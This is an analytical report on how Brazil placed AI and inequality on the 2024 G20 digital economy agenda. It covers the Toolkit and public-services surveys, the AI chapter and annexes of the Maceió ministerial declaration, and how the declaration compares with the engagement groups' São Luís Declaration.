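# AI in Brazil's 2024 G20 presidency and its Digital Economy Working Group

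## How did AI become a priority of Brazil's G20 presidency, and who led the work?

On 13 September 2024, in Maceió, Brazil, the digital economy ministers of the Group of Twenty (G20) adopted a declaration on digital inclusion with a chapter and an annex on artificial intelligence (AI). The ministers took on no legal obligations, but they accepted Brazil's concern, which it had pressed all year as chair, that AI may widen the gaps within and between countries unless more countries can take part in developing it (G20, 2024).

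### How the G20 works

The G20 consists of nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?*, its members account for about 85 percent of world output. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, and heads of state and government have also met since the 2008 financial crisis. The G20 has no headquarters or staff. One member at a time holds the presidency, from 1 December to 30 November, and sets the agenda and hosts the meetings for that year. Brazil held the presidency in 2024, after India and before South Africa.

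The G20 works on two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors lead one, and the leaders' personal representatives, or "sherpas", lead the other, the Sherpa track, which covers most subjects outside finance. Fifteen working groups reported to the sherpas in 2024, including the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG), where officials negotiate on digital policy. G20 Brasil's *Brasil's G20 Presidency*, an e-book from the presidency's communications service, explains that each group starts the year with an "issue note" listing the chair's priorities. Officials turn these into a draft over several meetings, and their ministers adopt the result. The sherpas then negotiate the declaration that the leaders issue at the annual summit.

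Every member must accept a text before the G20 can issue it. The text is not backed by a treaty, so it creates no duties under international law, and each government decides whether and how to act on it. Members disagree about whether this is a weakness. In a survey for the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), 35 percent of members said the G20 had not been effective in carrying out its earlier commitments. Some others said governments can agree only because the commitments are not binding.

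A chair can therefore choose the subject but not the conclusions, because one member that keeps objecting can block a sentence. It can also issue reports on its own responsibility, without negotiating them with the other members. Brazil published two such reports on AI alongside the ministers' negotiated declaration.

### AI in the G20 before 2024

Digital policy came late to the G20. A Portuguese background note on the presidency's website, the G20's *DEWG*, traces it to a single paragraph in the leaders' 2015 declaration. China set up a Digital Economy Task Force the next year. Ministers first named AI in 2018, under Argentina's presidency, in a list of "emerging technologies" that also included blockchain. The note calls that treatment superficial.

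Japan went further in 2019. At Tsukuba that June, the trade and digital economy ministers of the G20 (2019) attached a set of AI Principles to their statement. They took them from a recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, and so carried the OECD's ideas to governments outside it, such as China's and India's. There are five principles:

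- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The ministers stated that the principles were non-binding, but three quarters of the members in the South African G20 Presidency's later survey still identified them as a milestone.

The G20 did less on AI over the next few years. Saudi Arabia compiled a collection of national AI policies in 2020, and Italy converted the task force into a permanent working group, the DEWG, in 2021. In 2022, under Indonesia's presidency, the group's members could not agree on whether and how to mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so Indonesia issued a chair's summary instead of a joint ministerial declaration. India's three digital priorities for 2023 were public digital infrastructure, security and skills, not AI. But that September,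 the G20 leaders in New Delhi reaffirmed the 2019 AI principles, promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" and agreed to keep discussing international governance of AI.

Most of this concerned the qualities an AI system should have. The Tsukuba ministers did mention including developing countries, and the New Delhi leaders wanted to share the benefits of AI equitably. Brazil took up the question of who owns the computers, data and expertise, which the G20 had not yet treated as a subject of its own.

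### Why Brazil chose AI

Brazil announced its themes before its G20 presidency began. Embassy News reported that communications minister Juscelino Filho presented four at the 2023 ministers' meeting in Bengaluru: connectivity, AI, digital government and the integrity of information. His argument for including AI was still general, that governments could not avoid discussing its effects on society, good or bad. The other ministers welcomed the plan in their joint declaration.

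By early 2024 the AI theme had acquired a longer name and a sharper point. The four priorities of the DEWG now read:

1. digital inclusion and universal, meaningful connectivity
2. digital government and inclusive digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity
3. integrity of information online and trust in the digital economy
4. AI for inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction

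The working group's web page, the G20's *Digital Economy*, gives the presidency's reasons for making AI the fourth priority. The presidency argued that the debate on AI focused on generative models and ethical use, and paid too little attention to the few actors who hold the skills, datasets and infrastructure. As a result, it said, the debate did not reflect the world's variety of languages and cultures.

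After the working group's first meeting, Daniel Cavalcanti of the communications ministry said Brazil was raising the issue at the G20 because an idea that has won consensus there stands a better chance in any other multilateral forum. He called this the tactical objective and described the G20 as a place for building narratives and seeking consensus, in *Grupo de economia digital do G20 apresenta os primeiros resultados*, an article by Serpro, the government's IT company. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held the presidency one after another, and Cavalcanti told G20 Brasil, for *Brasil bets on digital inclusion to reduce inequalities* (2024), that Brazil also meant to use this run of developing countries to bring a growth agenda to the G20.

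### The ministries and the people

Five Brazilian bodies shared the work: the ministries of foreign affairs, of communications, of science, technology and innovation (MCTI), and of management and innovation in public services, together with the president's Secretariat for Social Communication (Secom). Official accounts differ on which of them was in charge. The G20's *Digital Economy WG*, a news item from April 2024, describes the communications ministry as coordinating the group in partnership with the others, while a G20 Brasil report on a data-protection event states that the foreign ministry headed the group's meetings. The two accounts are compatible if the foreign ministry led the negotiations and the communications ministry hosted the meetings. Ambassador Luciano Mazza, a career diplomat who directed the foreign ministry's department for science, technology and intellectual property,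 coordinated the officials. Communications minister Juscelino Filho opened the April meeting. Werner's *G20 Approves Landmark Digital Economy Agenda in Brazil* (2024) reports that he also hosted the ministers in September.

Each of the four priorities had its own lead official. Three international organisations supplied research and drafting as "knowledge partners": the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the OECD and UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture).

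| Priority | Lead official | Post in 2024 | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Renata Mielli | Special adviser to the minister, MCTI | UNESCO |
| Information integrity | João Brant | Secretary for digital policy, Secom | UNESCO |
| Digital government | Luanna Roncaratti | Deputy secretary for digital government, management ministry | OECD |
| Connectivity | Daniel Cavalcanti | General coordinator of public policies for telecommunications services, communications ministry | ITU |

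Mielli made the political case on AI. In February she told Serpro that Brazil wanted to reduce inequality in the chain of production behind AI, which she said was concentrated in a few companies even more than in a few countries. She added that passing a law would not end the debate on regulation. By September, the group had looked for ways for each country to develop technology that reflects its own culture, language, economy and ethnic make-up, she said in G20 Brasil's *For the first time, the fight against disinformation will be part of...* (2024). The presidency called this aim "AI autonomy", meaning a country's ability to build AI with its own resources and decide its own rules for it. Mielli also warned that unsafe systems could reproduce prejudice and deepen existing vulnerabilities, so Brazil's position still included the older ethical agenda.

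Mielli also coordinated the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) and chaired the board of NIC.br, according to her NIC.br biography, *Renata Mielli*. In CGI.br, representatives of government, business, academia and civil society set guidelines for the internet in Brazil. NIC.br is the non-profit organisation that carries out CGI.br's decisions and runs the .br domain. The official who led the government's work on AI therefore also headed the country's main forum for settling internet policy with people outside government. T20 Brasil's *São Luís Declaration* (2024) records that Ceweb, NIC.br's centre for web technologies, organised an AI conference in São Luís in June with three other organisations.

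Brant's subject overlapped with AI because the technology makes false content cheaper to produce and spread. He argued that disinformation troubled all of the world's largest economies, and that the hard part was acting against it while preserving freedom of expression. After the ministers met, he told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Arunachal Times, that the G20 had never before recognised the problem or called for transparency and accountability from digital platforms. Roncaratti presented her part as continuing India's work on public digital infrastructure, with principles for governing it and good practice in sharing data, and spoke of a digital government that leaves no one behind. A third of the world's population is offline, and Cavalcanti treated a decent connection as the precondition for everything else, pressing for new ways to finance networks and common measures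 of connection quality.

Mazza spoke mostly about the state of the talks. He said he sought convergence so that countries would find it easier to adopt common solutions. As chairs usually do, he reported good will from the other delegations throughout.

UNESCO worked with Brazil on the AI annex and supported one of the two studies. The G20 had taken its AI principles from the OECD in 2019. In Maceió, the ministers reaffirmed those principles alongside UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Almost every country belongs to UNESCO, which made it a fitting partner for a presidency that wanted more countries involved in AI. In a press release, UNESCO (2024) particularly emphasised the AI chapter.

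Ambassador Mauricio Lyrio, Brazil's sherpa and the foreign ministry's secretary for economic and financial affairs, supervised the negotiations across all fifteen working groups and had to prepare the leaders' text. In January 2025 he also became Brazil's negotiator in the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to Brasil de Fato. Mazza is now ambassador to Singapore, according to his official biography from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *His Excellency Luciano Mazza de Andrade*.

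### From Brasília to Maceió

The first meeting ended on 1 February 2024 with a general discussion of the four themes. Delegates met in Brasília from 18 to 20 April, where Juscelino Filho promised an agenda of development and of "overcoming inequalities in digital transformation". A seminar on AI and social equity also took place that month. At the meeting in São Luís, in the north-eastern state of Maranhão, from 11 to 13 June, Brazil shared an initial draft on AI with the other members, as Mielli explained in G20 Brasil's *G20 Radio Bulletin 111* (2024). The members then had three months to agree on it.

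The day after the São Luís meeting ended, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva made the same argument in Italy at the summit of the G7, the group of rich democracies. Lula described an unprecedented concentration of digital power in the hands of a few people and companies, based in an even smaller number of countries, according to a text from his office that Verdélio quoted for the news agency Agência Brasil. He asked for AI that also had the face of the Global South, and for international, intergovernmental governance of AI in which all states have a seat.

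The G20 cannot be that body because more than a hundred countries have no seat of their own in it. The United Nations is the more natural fit for Lula's demand, and Cavalcanti's tactical point was that agreement among the large economies was a step towards agreement elsewhere. The ministers in Maceió likewise presented their discussions as a contribution to the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on digital cooperation then being negotiated in New York. Nine days later, in *President Lula's speech at the Summit of the Future opening*, Lula called the compact a starting point for inclusive digital governance, but complained that the summit's results as a whole lacked ambition.

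The government presented the Brazilian AI plan in July 2024, between the São Luís and Maceió meetings. The research and advocacy organisation Data Privacy Brasil describes the plan as the culmination of Lula's calls for AI that suits Brazilian culture, language and social needs. Brazil had named AI as a G20 theme a year earlier, so the plan does not seem to have produced the G20 agenda. Both look more like products of one policy, and largely the same offices handled them. According to MCTI's slides, *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, MCTI coordinates the working group that monitors the plan, and the other four bodies that ran the DEWG for Brazil all have seats in it. The plan's title, "AI for the good of all", also resembles the G20 leaders' phrase in New Delhi, "for good and for all".

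Officials gathered in Maceió on 9 September to finish the text. Mazza acknowledged that delegations still differed on some details. On 10 September, four of the G20's officially recognised outside groups, representing civil society, labour, think tanks and women, published a joint statement on AI. The working group had reached consensus by the evening of 11 September, two days before the ministers were due to meet.

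The dispute that had blocked the ministerial declaration in 2022 was still unresolved. In a separate chair's statement, the Brazilian G20 Presidency (2024) noted that some participants had raised the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and that others did not think the G20 was the place to discuss them. It left both wars to the sherpas, so the digital ministers could adopt their declaration without addressing either war, and Lyrio would have to deal with the issue before the leaders met in Rio de Janeiro.

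## What did Brazil's studies of AI in the G20 find?

Brazil's evidence on AI came from a public seminar in April 2024 and two surveys of governments. The presidency published the survey results in two reports in August and September, shortly before the ministers met in Maceió. One report covers AI in public services, and the other covers whether countries have the laws, machines and people to develop AI themselves.

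### The seminar in Brasília

MCTI, the science ministry, held the seminar in Brasília on 17 April 2024. UNESCO, the foreign ministry, the data protection authority, NIC.br and CGI.br supported it, as did the official G20 groups for business, civil society and think tanks. The chair's summary, the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development*, sorts the discussion into six themes:

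1. unequal access to AI infrastructure
2. digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy
3. ethics and the effects of AI on society
4. training people to work with AI
5. governance and regulation
6. cooperation among countries

The main argument came under the first two themes. Participants took up Brazil's point about the concentration of AI resources and warned that developing countries could end up only exporting data to rich countries. They also saw a political problem, because a state controls its territory but technology companies may make the decisions in its "digital territory". They proposed four priorities for developing countries: trained people, rules for data, investment in computing, and regulation of platforms. They also suggested that industry and universities share computing resources across borders, so researchers from poorer countries could use them without emigrating.

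The participants distinguished futuristic AI that needs very large investments from AI for practical needs such as medical care, farming and disaster management. If that distinction holds, a country could gain a good deal from AI without spending as much as the largest companies.

According to the summary, 80 percent of data centres are in developed countries, funding for generative AI grew from 50 million dollars in 2014 to around 10 billion, and the world's data centres used more electricity in 2022 than Italy or Norway. The summary gives no source for these figures. It also reports a consensus on fair access to AI without showing who argued what, and the two speakers it quotes by name were both Brazilian officials. It is therefore better evidence of the presidency's case than of what businesses or other governments thought of it.

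### How the Toolkit works

For its larger study, Brazil adapted UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology. UNESCO developed the method to help its member states carry out the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which they had adopted in 2021, and launched it in Prague in December 2022. An annex to the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Mapping the Development, Deployment and Adoption of AI for Enhanced Public Services* (2024) describes how it works. The questions cover legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological dimensions. Each dimension is divided into indicators. Some are numbers, preferably from public datasets, and others describe laws and institutions. The method produces a report on one country's strengths and gaps. UNESCO has a separate tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, for examining a single AI system.

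Brazil's version is the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024). It keeps UNESCO's five dimensions, slightly renamed, and adds one on national policies and strategies before them. Brazil also added data on who has the technology and skilled people needed to develop AI, the question it had brought to the G20.

| Dimension | Example of a question to governments |
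|---|---|
| National policies and strategies | Has your country issued a national AI strategy? |
| Infrastructure | Does it have high-performance computers that can be used for AI? |
| Science and education | Does it measure public and private spending on AI research? |
| Law and regulation | Must people be notified of automated decisions? |
| Society and culture | Is there data to train AI in its indigenous languages? |
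| Workforce | Does it have a strategy for the effects of AI on jobs? |

Seventeen G20 members answered the questionnaire, as did seven guest countries (Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Singapore, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay). Mexico, South Africa, the European Union and the African Union did not, so the survey on global inequality in AI had no African respondents. The drafters then added figures from bodies such as the ITU, the OECD and the World Bank, and many of the charts based on this outside data include Mexico and South Africa.

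The presidency called the Toolkit an initial assessment and said it did not aim to rank or benchmark countries. That probably made it easier for governments to take part. But it also means the Toolkit has no overall score and no threshold for counting a country as ready, so readers have to draw their own comparisons from 41 charts.

### What governments reported

Most members had the basic policy documents. Fifteen of the seventeen reported a national AI strategy, and the other two, evidently Argentina and Australia, were still preparing one. Twelve had spread responsibility for AI over several bodies, while four had a single lead authority, such as Saudi Arabia's Data and AI Authority. Fifteen had issued ethics guidelines, and eleven planned to implement UNESCO's Recommendation. Fewer members said yes as the questions became more specific:

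| Reported by the government | Members answering yes, of 17 |
|---|---|
| National AI strategy | 15 |
| Guidelines on AI ethics | 15 |
| Law or policy to reduce the digital gender gap | 13 |
| Specific legislation or regulatory measures on AI | 11 |
| Duty to notify people of automated decisions | 9 |
| Measure to reduce the digital gap between rich and poor or town and country | 7 |
| Measure on AI's effect on the environment | 7 |
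| Online data to train AI in indigenous languages | 4 |

The sixth row is the most revealing for a presidency that had made inequality its theme, because equal numbers of members answered yes and no. Oddly, the list of main results omits this and includes a call for policies on the environment and the gender gap, although thirteen members already had a policy on gender. The last row is harder to interpret because six governments replied that the question on indigenous languages did not apply to them.

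Members that answered "yes" to the same question could also mean different things. All seventeen said they had a data protection and privacy law, but the United States explained that it has no comprehensive federal law, only separate ones for areas such as health, credit and children's data. The Toolkit lists the United Kingdom and Canada among the countries with AI-specific measures. The United Kingdom cited a policy paper and the government's response to it, while Canada cited several directives and guides and a bill that had not passed. The US entry in the table of national strategies is a 2023 executive order. The survey shows that nearly every government had written something about AI, but not whether the documents are binding or have changed anything.

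Governments were also asked in the questionnaire what international cooperation on AI should achieve. Their main priority was common standards and risk management, so that different countries' rules can work together. Helping developing countries close the gap in AI came second, which showed support for Brazil's theme. Sharing AI knowledge and releasing technology on open-source terms, which would have given other countries the technology itself, came last.

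### The gap in resources

The outside data bear more directly on Brazil's claim that a few countries dominate AI. The figures below come from the Toolkit's charts.

| Country | Data centres, 2024 | Share of AI publications, 2022 | AI patents granted, 2021 | Share of contributions to AI projects on GitHub, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,626 | 11.7% | 9,447 | 14.5% |
| China | 176 | 21.7% | 1,407 | 2.5% |
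| Japan | 115 | 2.3% | 2,012 | 1.2% |
| Germany | 312 | 3.3% | 397 | 3.2% |
| India | 231 | 6.0% | 42 | 23.4% |
| Brazil | 127 | 1.2% | 39 | 4.3% |
| Turkey | 70 | 1.2% | 1 | 1.8% |

The United States had more data centres than the other fifteen countries in that chart combined. Nine developed members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Canada, Australia, France, Japan, Italy and South Korea) had about 85 percent of the total. The seminar's unsourced figure of 80 percent therefore looks plausible, though the chart covers only part of the G20 and no other countries.

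A count of data centres is a rough measure of computing power, because a small facility counts as much as a huge one. The numbers come from Datacenter Map, a commercial directory that seems to cover some countries much better than others. It lists only three cloud providers in China and one in South Korea, for example, so China's real share of data centres is probably higher than the chart shows.

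Patents look even more concentrated. The United States accounts for about 60 percent of those in the chart, while Brazil and India together have 81, or half a percent. But the countries are described as "having granted" patents, which may mean the patents were counted by patent office. If so, the chart shows where companies sought protection, which is not always where they made the invention.

China and the United States lead in AI research. China published more AI papers than any other country and received 37 percent of citations, against 19 percent for the United States. The citation shares in the chart add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because a paper written by researchers in several countries counts for each of them. Indonesia published more AI papers than Japan or France but received only 0.6 percent of citations, so the number of papers alone is a poor measure of a country's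 influence.

India and Brazil do better on measures of skills. India supplied almost a quarter of the contributions to AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and Brazil came third. After adjustment for occupation, members of the professional network LinkedIn in India reported AI skills at 2.75 times the global average, compared with 2.2 times in the United States and 1.2 times in Brazil. Both measures are rough, since anyone can contribute to a GitHub project and LinkedIn users describe their own skills. Still, they fit well with Brazil's argument that the two countries have many people who can work on AI but lack the infrastructure and the ownership of the results.

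The chart of supercomputers is wrong. It cites the TOP500 list, which ranks 500 machines, but shows 383 in China and 171 in the United States, a total of 554. The American figure is credible because the US government reported 161 systems on the previous list. In the survey itself, fourteen members said they had high-performance computers suitable for AI, and only one estimated that it had more than a hundred.

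Spending would also be a useful measure, but few members track what they spend on AI research. The United States reported that its federal budget for AI research outside defence rose from 2.4 billion dollars in 2019 to 3.1 billion in 2024. Canada reported about 240 million Canadian dollars in research grants for 2022–23. A repeated chart on the quality of national statistics appears where one comparing overall research spending should be. Some governments described plans for computing power. Canada had announced 2 billion Canadian dollars for it, and India intended to build a system with at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models.

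### AI in public services

The Mapping report covers governments' own use of AI. Its 23 respondents were again seventeen members plus guests. This time the African Union responded, but India and Singapore, a guest, did not. Mexico, the European Union and South Africa, which was about to take over the presidency, are missing from both surveys.

Every respondent except the African Union said it already used AI. Seventeen used it in general public services, fifteen in social protection, fifteen in public order and safety, fourteen in education and twelve in health. The most common aim was to make internal work more efficient, and the second was to respond to the public more quickly. Many of the examples are office tools. France uses a language model to summarise legislative proposals, Britain was developing software to find themes in replies to public consultations, and Brazil's federal audit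 court has its own writing assistant, ChatTCU. Other uses affect people more directly. French tax officials were testing software to find undeclared swimming pools in satellite images, and Germany uses AI to choose which workplaces its safety inspectors should visit.

The study found two strategies for introducing such systems. Saudi Arabia, South Korea, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Canada mainly begin with guidelines on ethics, legal compliance and procedure. France and Brazil mainly begin with small-scale experiments to find a system's risks before extending it. The two strategies overlap, since countries in the first group also run pilot projects.

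The report's most critical finding is that few countries have comprehensive ways to assess and reduce the risks that AI in public services poses to people. Twenty-one of the 23 respondents said their national AI strategy dealt with ethics, equity and inequality. For AI in public services, only 12 had provisions on ethical concerns such as fairness and privacy, and nine covered the effects on marginalised groups, indigenous people and those on low incomes. The drafters attributed these gaps to the speed of technical change, the newness of AI in government and differences in capacity.

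The numbers support that conclusion only in part. Nine governments answered yes on marginalised groups, three answered no, and eleven are listed as "N/A", which may mean that they skipped the question or that they had no separate strategy for the public sector. Nine may also be too high a count. The question was whether a strategy addresses the possible effects, and a government could answer yes if its strategy had a paragraph about them but no procedure for finding out who is harmed. The executive summary also goes too far in saying that most countries have no body responsible for AI strategy in the public sector. The report names responsible bodies in twelve of the 23.

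Governments supplied most of the descriptions themselves, and the examples include no error rates, complaints or savings because the presidency did not set out to evaluate individual systems. These omissions matter most for policing, because the closing chapter presents predictive policing and surveillance as ways to improve public safety without giving evidence of how well they work or whom they affect.

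Canada has the clearest example of a fuller procedure. Its federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with more than 80 questions, for automated decision systems. One question is whether the people using a service are particularly vulnerable, and a separate rule requires departments to analyse effects by gender. The government has published such an assessment for software that helps officers review unemployment insurance claims by identifying cases where a review would change nothing. The United States required its agencies to test AI under real conditions, look for discrimination, and let people opt out or appeal in certain cases.

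## What did the ministers agree on AI in Maceió?

The declaration the G20 ministers adopted in Maceió has 27 paragraphs and four annexes. Its AI chapter is paragraphs 17 to 23. Paragraph 15, in the chapter on information integrity, covers AI that selects, moderates or generates online content, and Annex 4 covers the resources a country needs to develop AI. The ministers shared Brazil's concern about inequality but promised very little in response, and they accepted Brazil's ideas in a milder form than in the presidency's own Toolkit.

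### What the ministers promised

G20 texts are not legally binding, so the strength of a provision depends largely on its verb. A government that "commits to" a policy has gone further than one that "recognises" a problem. The table lists the AI provisions roughly from strongest to weakest.

| The ministers' verb | What it applies to | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to | Risk-based, human-centric, development-oriented and innovation-friendly AI policy; more cooperation and discussion | 19 |
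| Reaffirm | The G20 AI principles of 2019 and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 17 |
| Call for | Cooperation on capacity building, joint research, knowledge sharing and voluntary technology transfer | 21 |
| Welcome | Annex 4 | 19 |
| Encourage | Exchanges on the use of AI in various sectors | 22 |
| Recognise or acknowledge | The AI divide and the need to narrow it; two UN resolutions on AI; members' AI projects in public services | 18, 20, 22 |
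| None (they record what Brazil did) | The Toolkit, which Brazil "presented" | 21 |

The ministers' firmest commitment was to a type of AI policy that they described with four adjectives, including "risk-based", but did not define. "Risk-based" usually means stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. They added that policy should be consistent with "applicable legal frameworks" on privacy, human rights and intellectual property, which leaves each government with the laws it already has. The European Union, which had a new and binding AI Act, and the United States, which had an executive order, could both accept this without changing their policies.

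Brazil's main concern appears in the call for cooperation. The ministers wanted developing countries to help develop AI as well as use it, and mentioned data, computing power and open-source technology as ways to do this. This was new, since the leaders in New Delhi had spoken mainly of sharing the benefits. However, technology transfer is to be "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", so a technology's owner, usually a company, can refuse to share it or can set a price. The ministers also did not specify who should provide training, research partners or computers.

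Paragraph 20 deals most directly with inequality, but in it the ministers only recognised the problem. They wrote that AI systems "should seek to reflect" a range of languages, cultures, races and regions, using varied and representative data. The copy of the G20 (2024) declaration on the British government's website lacks this paragraph, apparently by mistake, since the numbering jumps from 19 to 21.

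The ministers also treated Brazil's documents differently from one another. They welcomed Annex 4, so later G20 meetings can cite it as common ground. They only recorded the Toolkit, which remains a presidency document, as does the Mapping report on public services. Members answered both surveys but did not adopt the conclusions Brazil drew from their answers.

### AI and online information

The most specific requirements for AI systems are outside the AI chapter. In paragraph 15, the ministers wrote that AI in "information ecosystems" should be ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable, with human oversight, especially when its purpose is to personalise, moderate or generate content. They considered it important to reduce biases that could particularly harm vulnerable people. They also believed that technical methods for showing where content comes from may help users spot AI-generated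 material and manipulation.

Annex 3 lists policies that countries could adopt for the same purpose. For example, governments could help independent researchers get access to data from platforms and AI systems, while protecting privacy and industrial secrets. They could also encourage digital companies to publish their checks on how their products affect human rights.

The Associated Press' *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation* presented ethics, transparency, accountability and human oversight as guidelines for developing AI in general, which is too broad. The ministers asked for human oversight and auditable systems only in paragraph 15, so they did not extend those requirements to AI in hiring, policing or welfare, where a mistake can do at least as much damage as a misleading post.

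### What the AI chapter lacks

The AI chapter contains no funding, targets, deadlines or procedure for monitoring what governments do. The connectivity chapter of the same declaration has some of these. In it, the ministers reaffirmed a promise to halve the digital gender gap by 2030, noted that development banks and private investors could help finance networks, and attached a list of voluntary indicators, such as the price of a mobile data plan. Annex 4 recommends investment in AI technology, infrastructure and education, but doesn't give an amount or name a funder. The closest thing to a follow-up is paragraph 26, where the ministers welcomed South Africa's plan to continue working on AI the next year.

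The ministers repeatedly used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", but they also did not ask developers to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, report the results or let governments examine a model before its release. They cited neither the Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, nor the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary guidance for developers. A government could do everything in the chapter without having any policy on the most powerful systems. These omissions are consistent with Brazil's agenda, which was about who owns the resources.

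### From "autonomy" to "empowerment"

Annex 4 closely follows the opening pages of the Toolkit by the G20 Digital Economy Working Group. Both have seven findings in the same order, three recommendations and almost the same closing sentence. Readers can therefore compare them line by line to see how Brazil's own text differs from the one every member accepted.

| Subject | Toolkit | Annex 4 |
|---|---|---|
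| Brazil's third priority | "Digital and AI autonomy" | "Digital and AI empowerment" |
| Who has the key resources | A few big corporations and countries | "Not all countries" have access |
| AI research and patents | "An important concentration" | Innovation capacity "differs across countries" |
| Gaps in infrastructure | Data centres, cloud services and computing capacity | "Relevant AI resources for sustainable development" |
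| First recommendation | Give priority to establishing guidelines and compatible frameworks | Exchange more on policy, with a view to compatible frameworks |
| Second recommendation | Enhance "local AI infrastructure" and ensure fair access to datasets and computing power | Enhance "AI enabling environments" and AI-related resources |
| Third recommendation | Regulation that lets nations manage their AI infrastructure independently | Governance that lets countries improve their AI capacity and readiness |

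Nearly all the changes play down the concentration of AI. The Toolkit describes a few companies and countries as holding the resources that others need, while Annex 4 says only that some countries have less than others and does not mention the companies. A reader of Annex 4 alone would not learn that Brazil saw this concentration as the central problem.

The recommendations in Annex 4 are also worded more weakly than the Toolkit, in which the presidency urged or encouraged G20 members to act. They start with "enhancing", "strengthening" and "developing" and have no subject, so no one in particular is responsible for carrying them out. Annex 4 also attributes both the findings and the recommendations to Brazil's presidency, even though all the ministers welcomed the document.

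"Autonomy" and "empowerment" are different aims. Autonomy means that a country builds its own AI and makes its own rules. In a footnote to the Toolkit, the presidency added that autonomy may include control over the supply chain, from datasets to hardware. The presidency traced the idea to a growing fear that countries could be cut off from computer chips or lose control over their citizens' data. It admitted that, without international cooperation, such policies could fragment markets and weaken the connections between countries. Empowerment only requires a country to become more capable. For example, if a government trains engineers to use a foreign company's cloud service, the country is more empowered but perhaps no more autonomous.

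Part of the original idea survived. Annex 4 recommends improving poorer countries' capacity "to determine their own digital and AI future", which resembles half of the Toolkit's definition. The Toolkit's third recommendation uses "autonomy" in its heading but "empowerment" in the text below, so Brazil itself may have begun to soften the term. Participants at the April seminar had used a stronger one, "digital sovereignty".

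Neither text shows who asked for the changes. Renata Mielli, who negotiated on AI for Brazil, told the Associated Press that countries including China and the United States had raised disagreements, but she declined to elaborate. Luciano Mazza had mentioned only differences over details. The United States, which has by far the most data centres in the Toolkit's chart, may have objected to "concentration" and "autonomy". China, which publishes the most AI research, could also have disliked "concentration", and some governments may have objected to "autonomy" because they feared barriers to trade and data.

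The outcome fits a longer pattern. Turobov (2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. Turobov considers this a strength because it has let governments cooperate despite the rivalry between the United States and China, but adds that the G20 has left broader economic power structures largely unexamined. The presidency had warned in the Toolkit that the present situation could increase "geopolitical competition", but Annex 4 does not include that warning.

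### What groups outside government asked for

The G20's engagement groups for civil society (C20), labour (L20), think tanks (T20) and women (W20) had asked for much more in the São Luís Declaration, their joint statement of 10 September. They had laid the groundwork for it at T20's AI conference in June. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they expected a joint text to carry more weight than separate recommendations. The table compares the main requests in the text from T20 Brasil with the ministers' declaration and its annexes.

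| Request in the São Luís Declaration | Ministers' response |
|---|---|
| Varied and representative data for AI | Included in paragraph 20 |
| Compatible AI rules in different countries | Included in Annex 4 |
| Data access for qualified researchers | Listed as an option in Annex 3 |
| Mandatory publication of human rights impact assessments for high-risk AI | No duty; Annex 3 suggests encouraging companies to publish some human rights checks |
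| Public reports on what advanced models can and cannot do | Not included |
| A scientific panel on AI, based in the Global South | Not included |
| Development aid to help poorer countries take part in AI | Not included |
| Reform of intellectual property | Not included; the ministers repeatedly called for respect for intellectual property |
| Collective bargaining, fair pay and shorter hours without a pay cut | Not included; Annex 4 recommends training |

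The ministers mostly accepted the requests that were easy to meet and left out those that would have imposed a duty on companies or an expense on governments. One example is the impact assessments, which Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2024), in *Transformação Digital Inclusiva*, describe as combining ordinary risk management with participation by the people affected. They argue that outsiders must also be able to examine the results. The four groups also wanted people to be able to contest automated decisions, and governments to combine the risk-based approach with one based on rights. The ministers committed only to the risk-based approach.

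The two texts differ on intellectual property. The groups argued that large digital companies stifle innovation by keeping data as trade secrets, and that this secrecy makes AI systems impossible to explain. The ministers supported open-source technology and open data but did not suggest changing the rules on ownership.

The groups wanted the scientific panel to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. They wanted it based in the Global South to correct for the power of richer countries. In Maceió, the ministers merely looked forward to a report from the UN's advisory body on AI, though the UN later set up its own panel.

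The four groups' concerns about labour fared worst. The groups had drawn attention to the very insecure work of people who label data for AI systems, and wanted workers to help shape public policy on AI, but the AI chapter does not mention workers. In paragraph 25, the ministers noted the contributions of engagement groups and named six, including C20, T20 and W20, but left L20 among the unnamed "others".

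Even where the texts agree, it is hard to tell whether the groups influenced the ministers. The officials reached consensus the day after the São Luís Declaration appeared, but the groups had been in contact with them for months. Both texts share a phrase about developing countries' technical "expertise and capacities", but the four groups credited it to a UN resolution. Bioni and colleagues, who took part in T20's work on digital policy, judged that the ministers' declaration reflected the groups' approach "to a certain extent". Another T20 proposal, a forum called Data20 to link the engagement groups with the sherpas on data policy, does not appear in the ministers' text.

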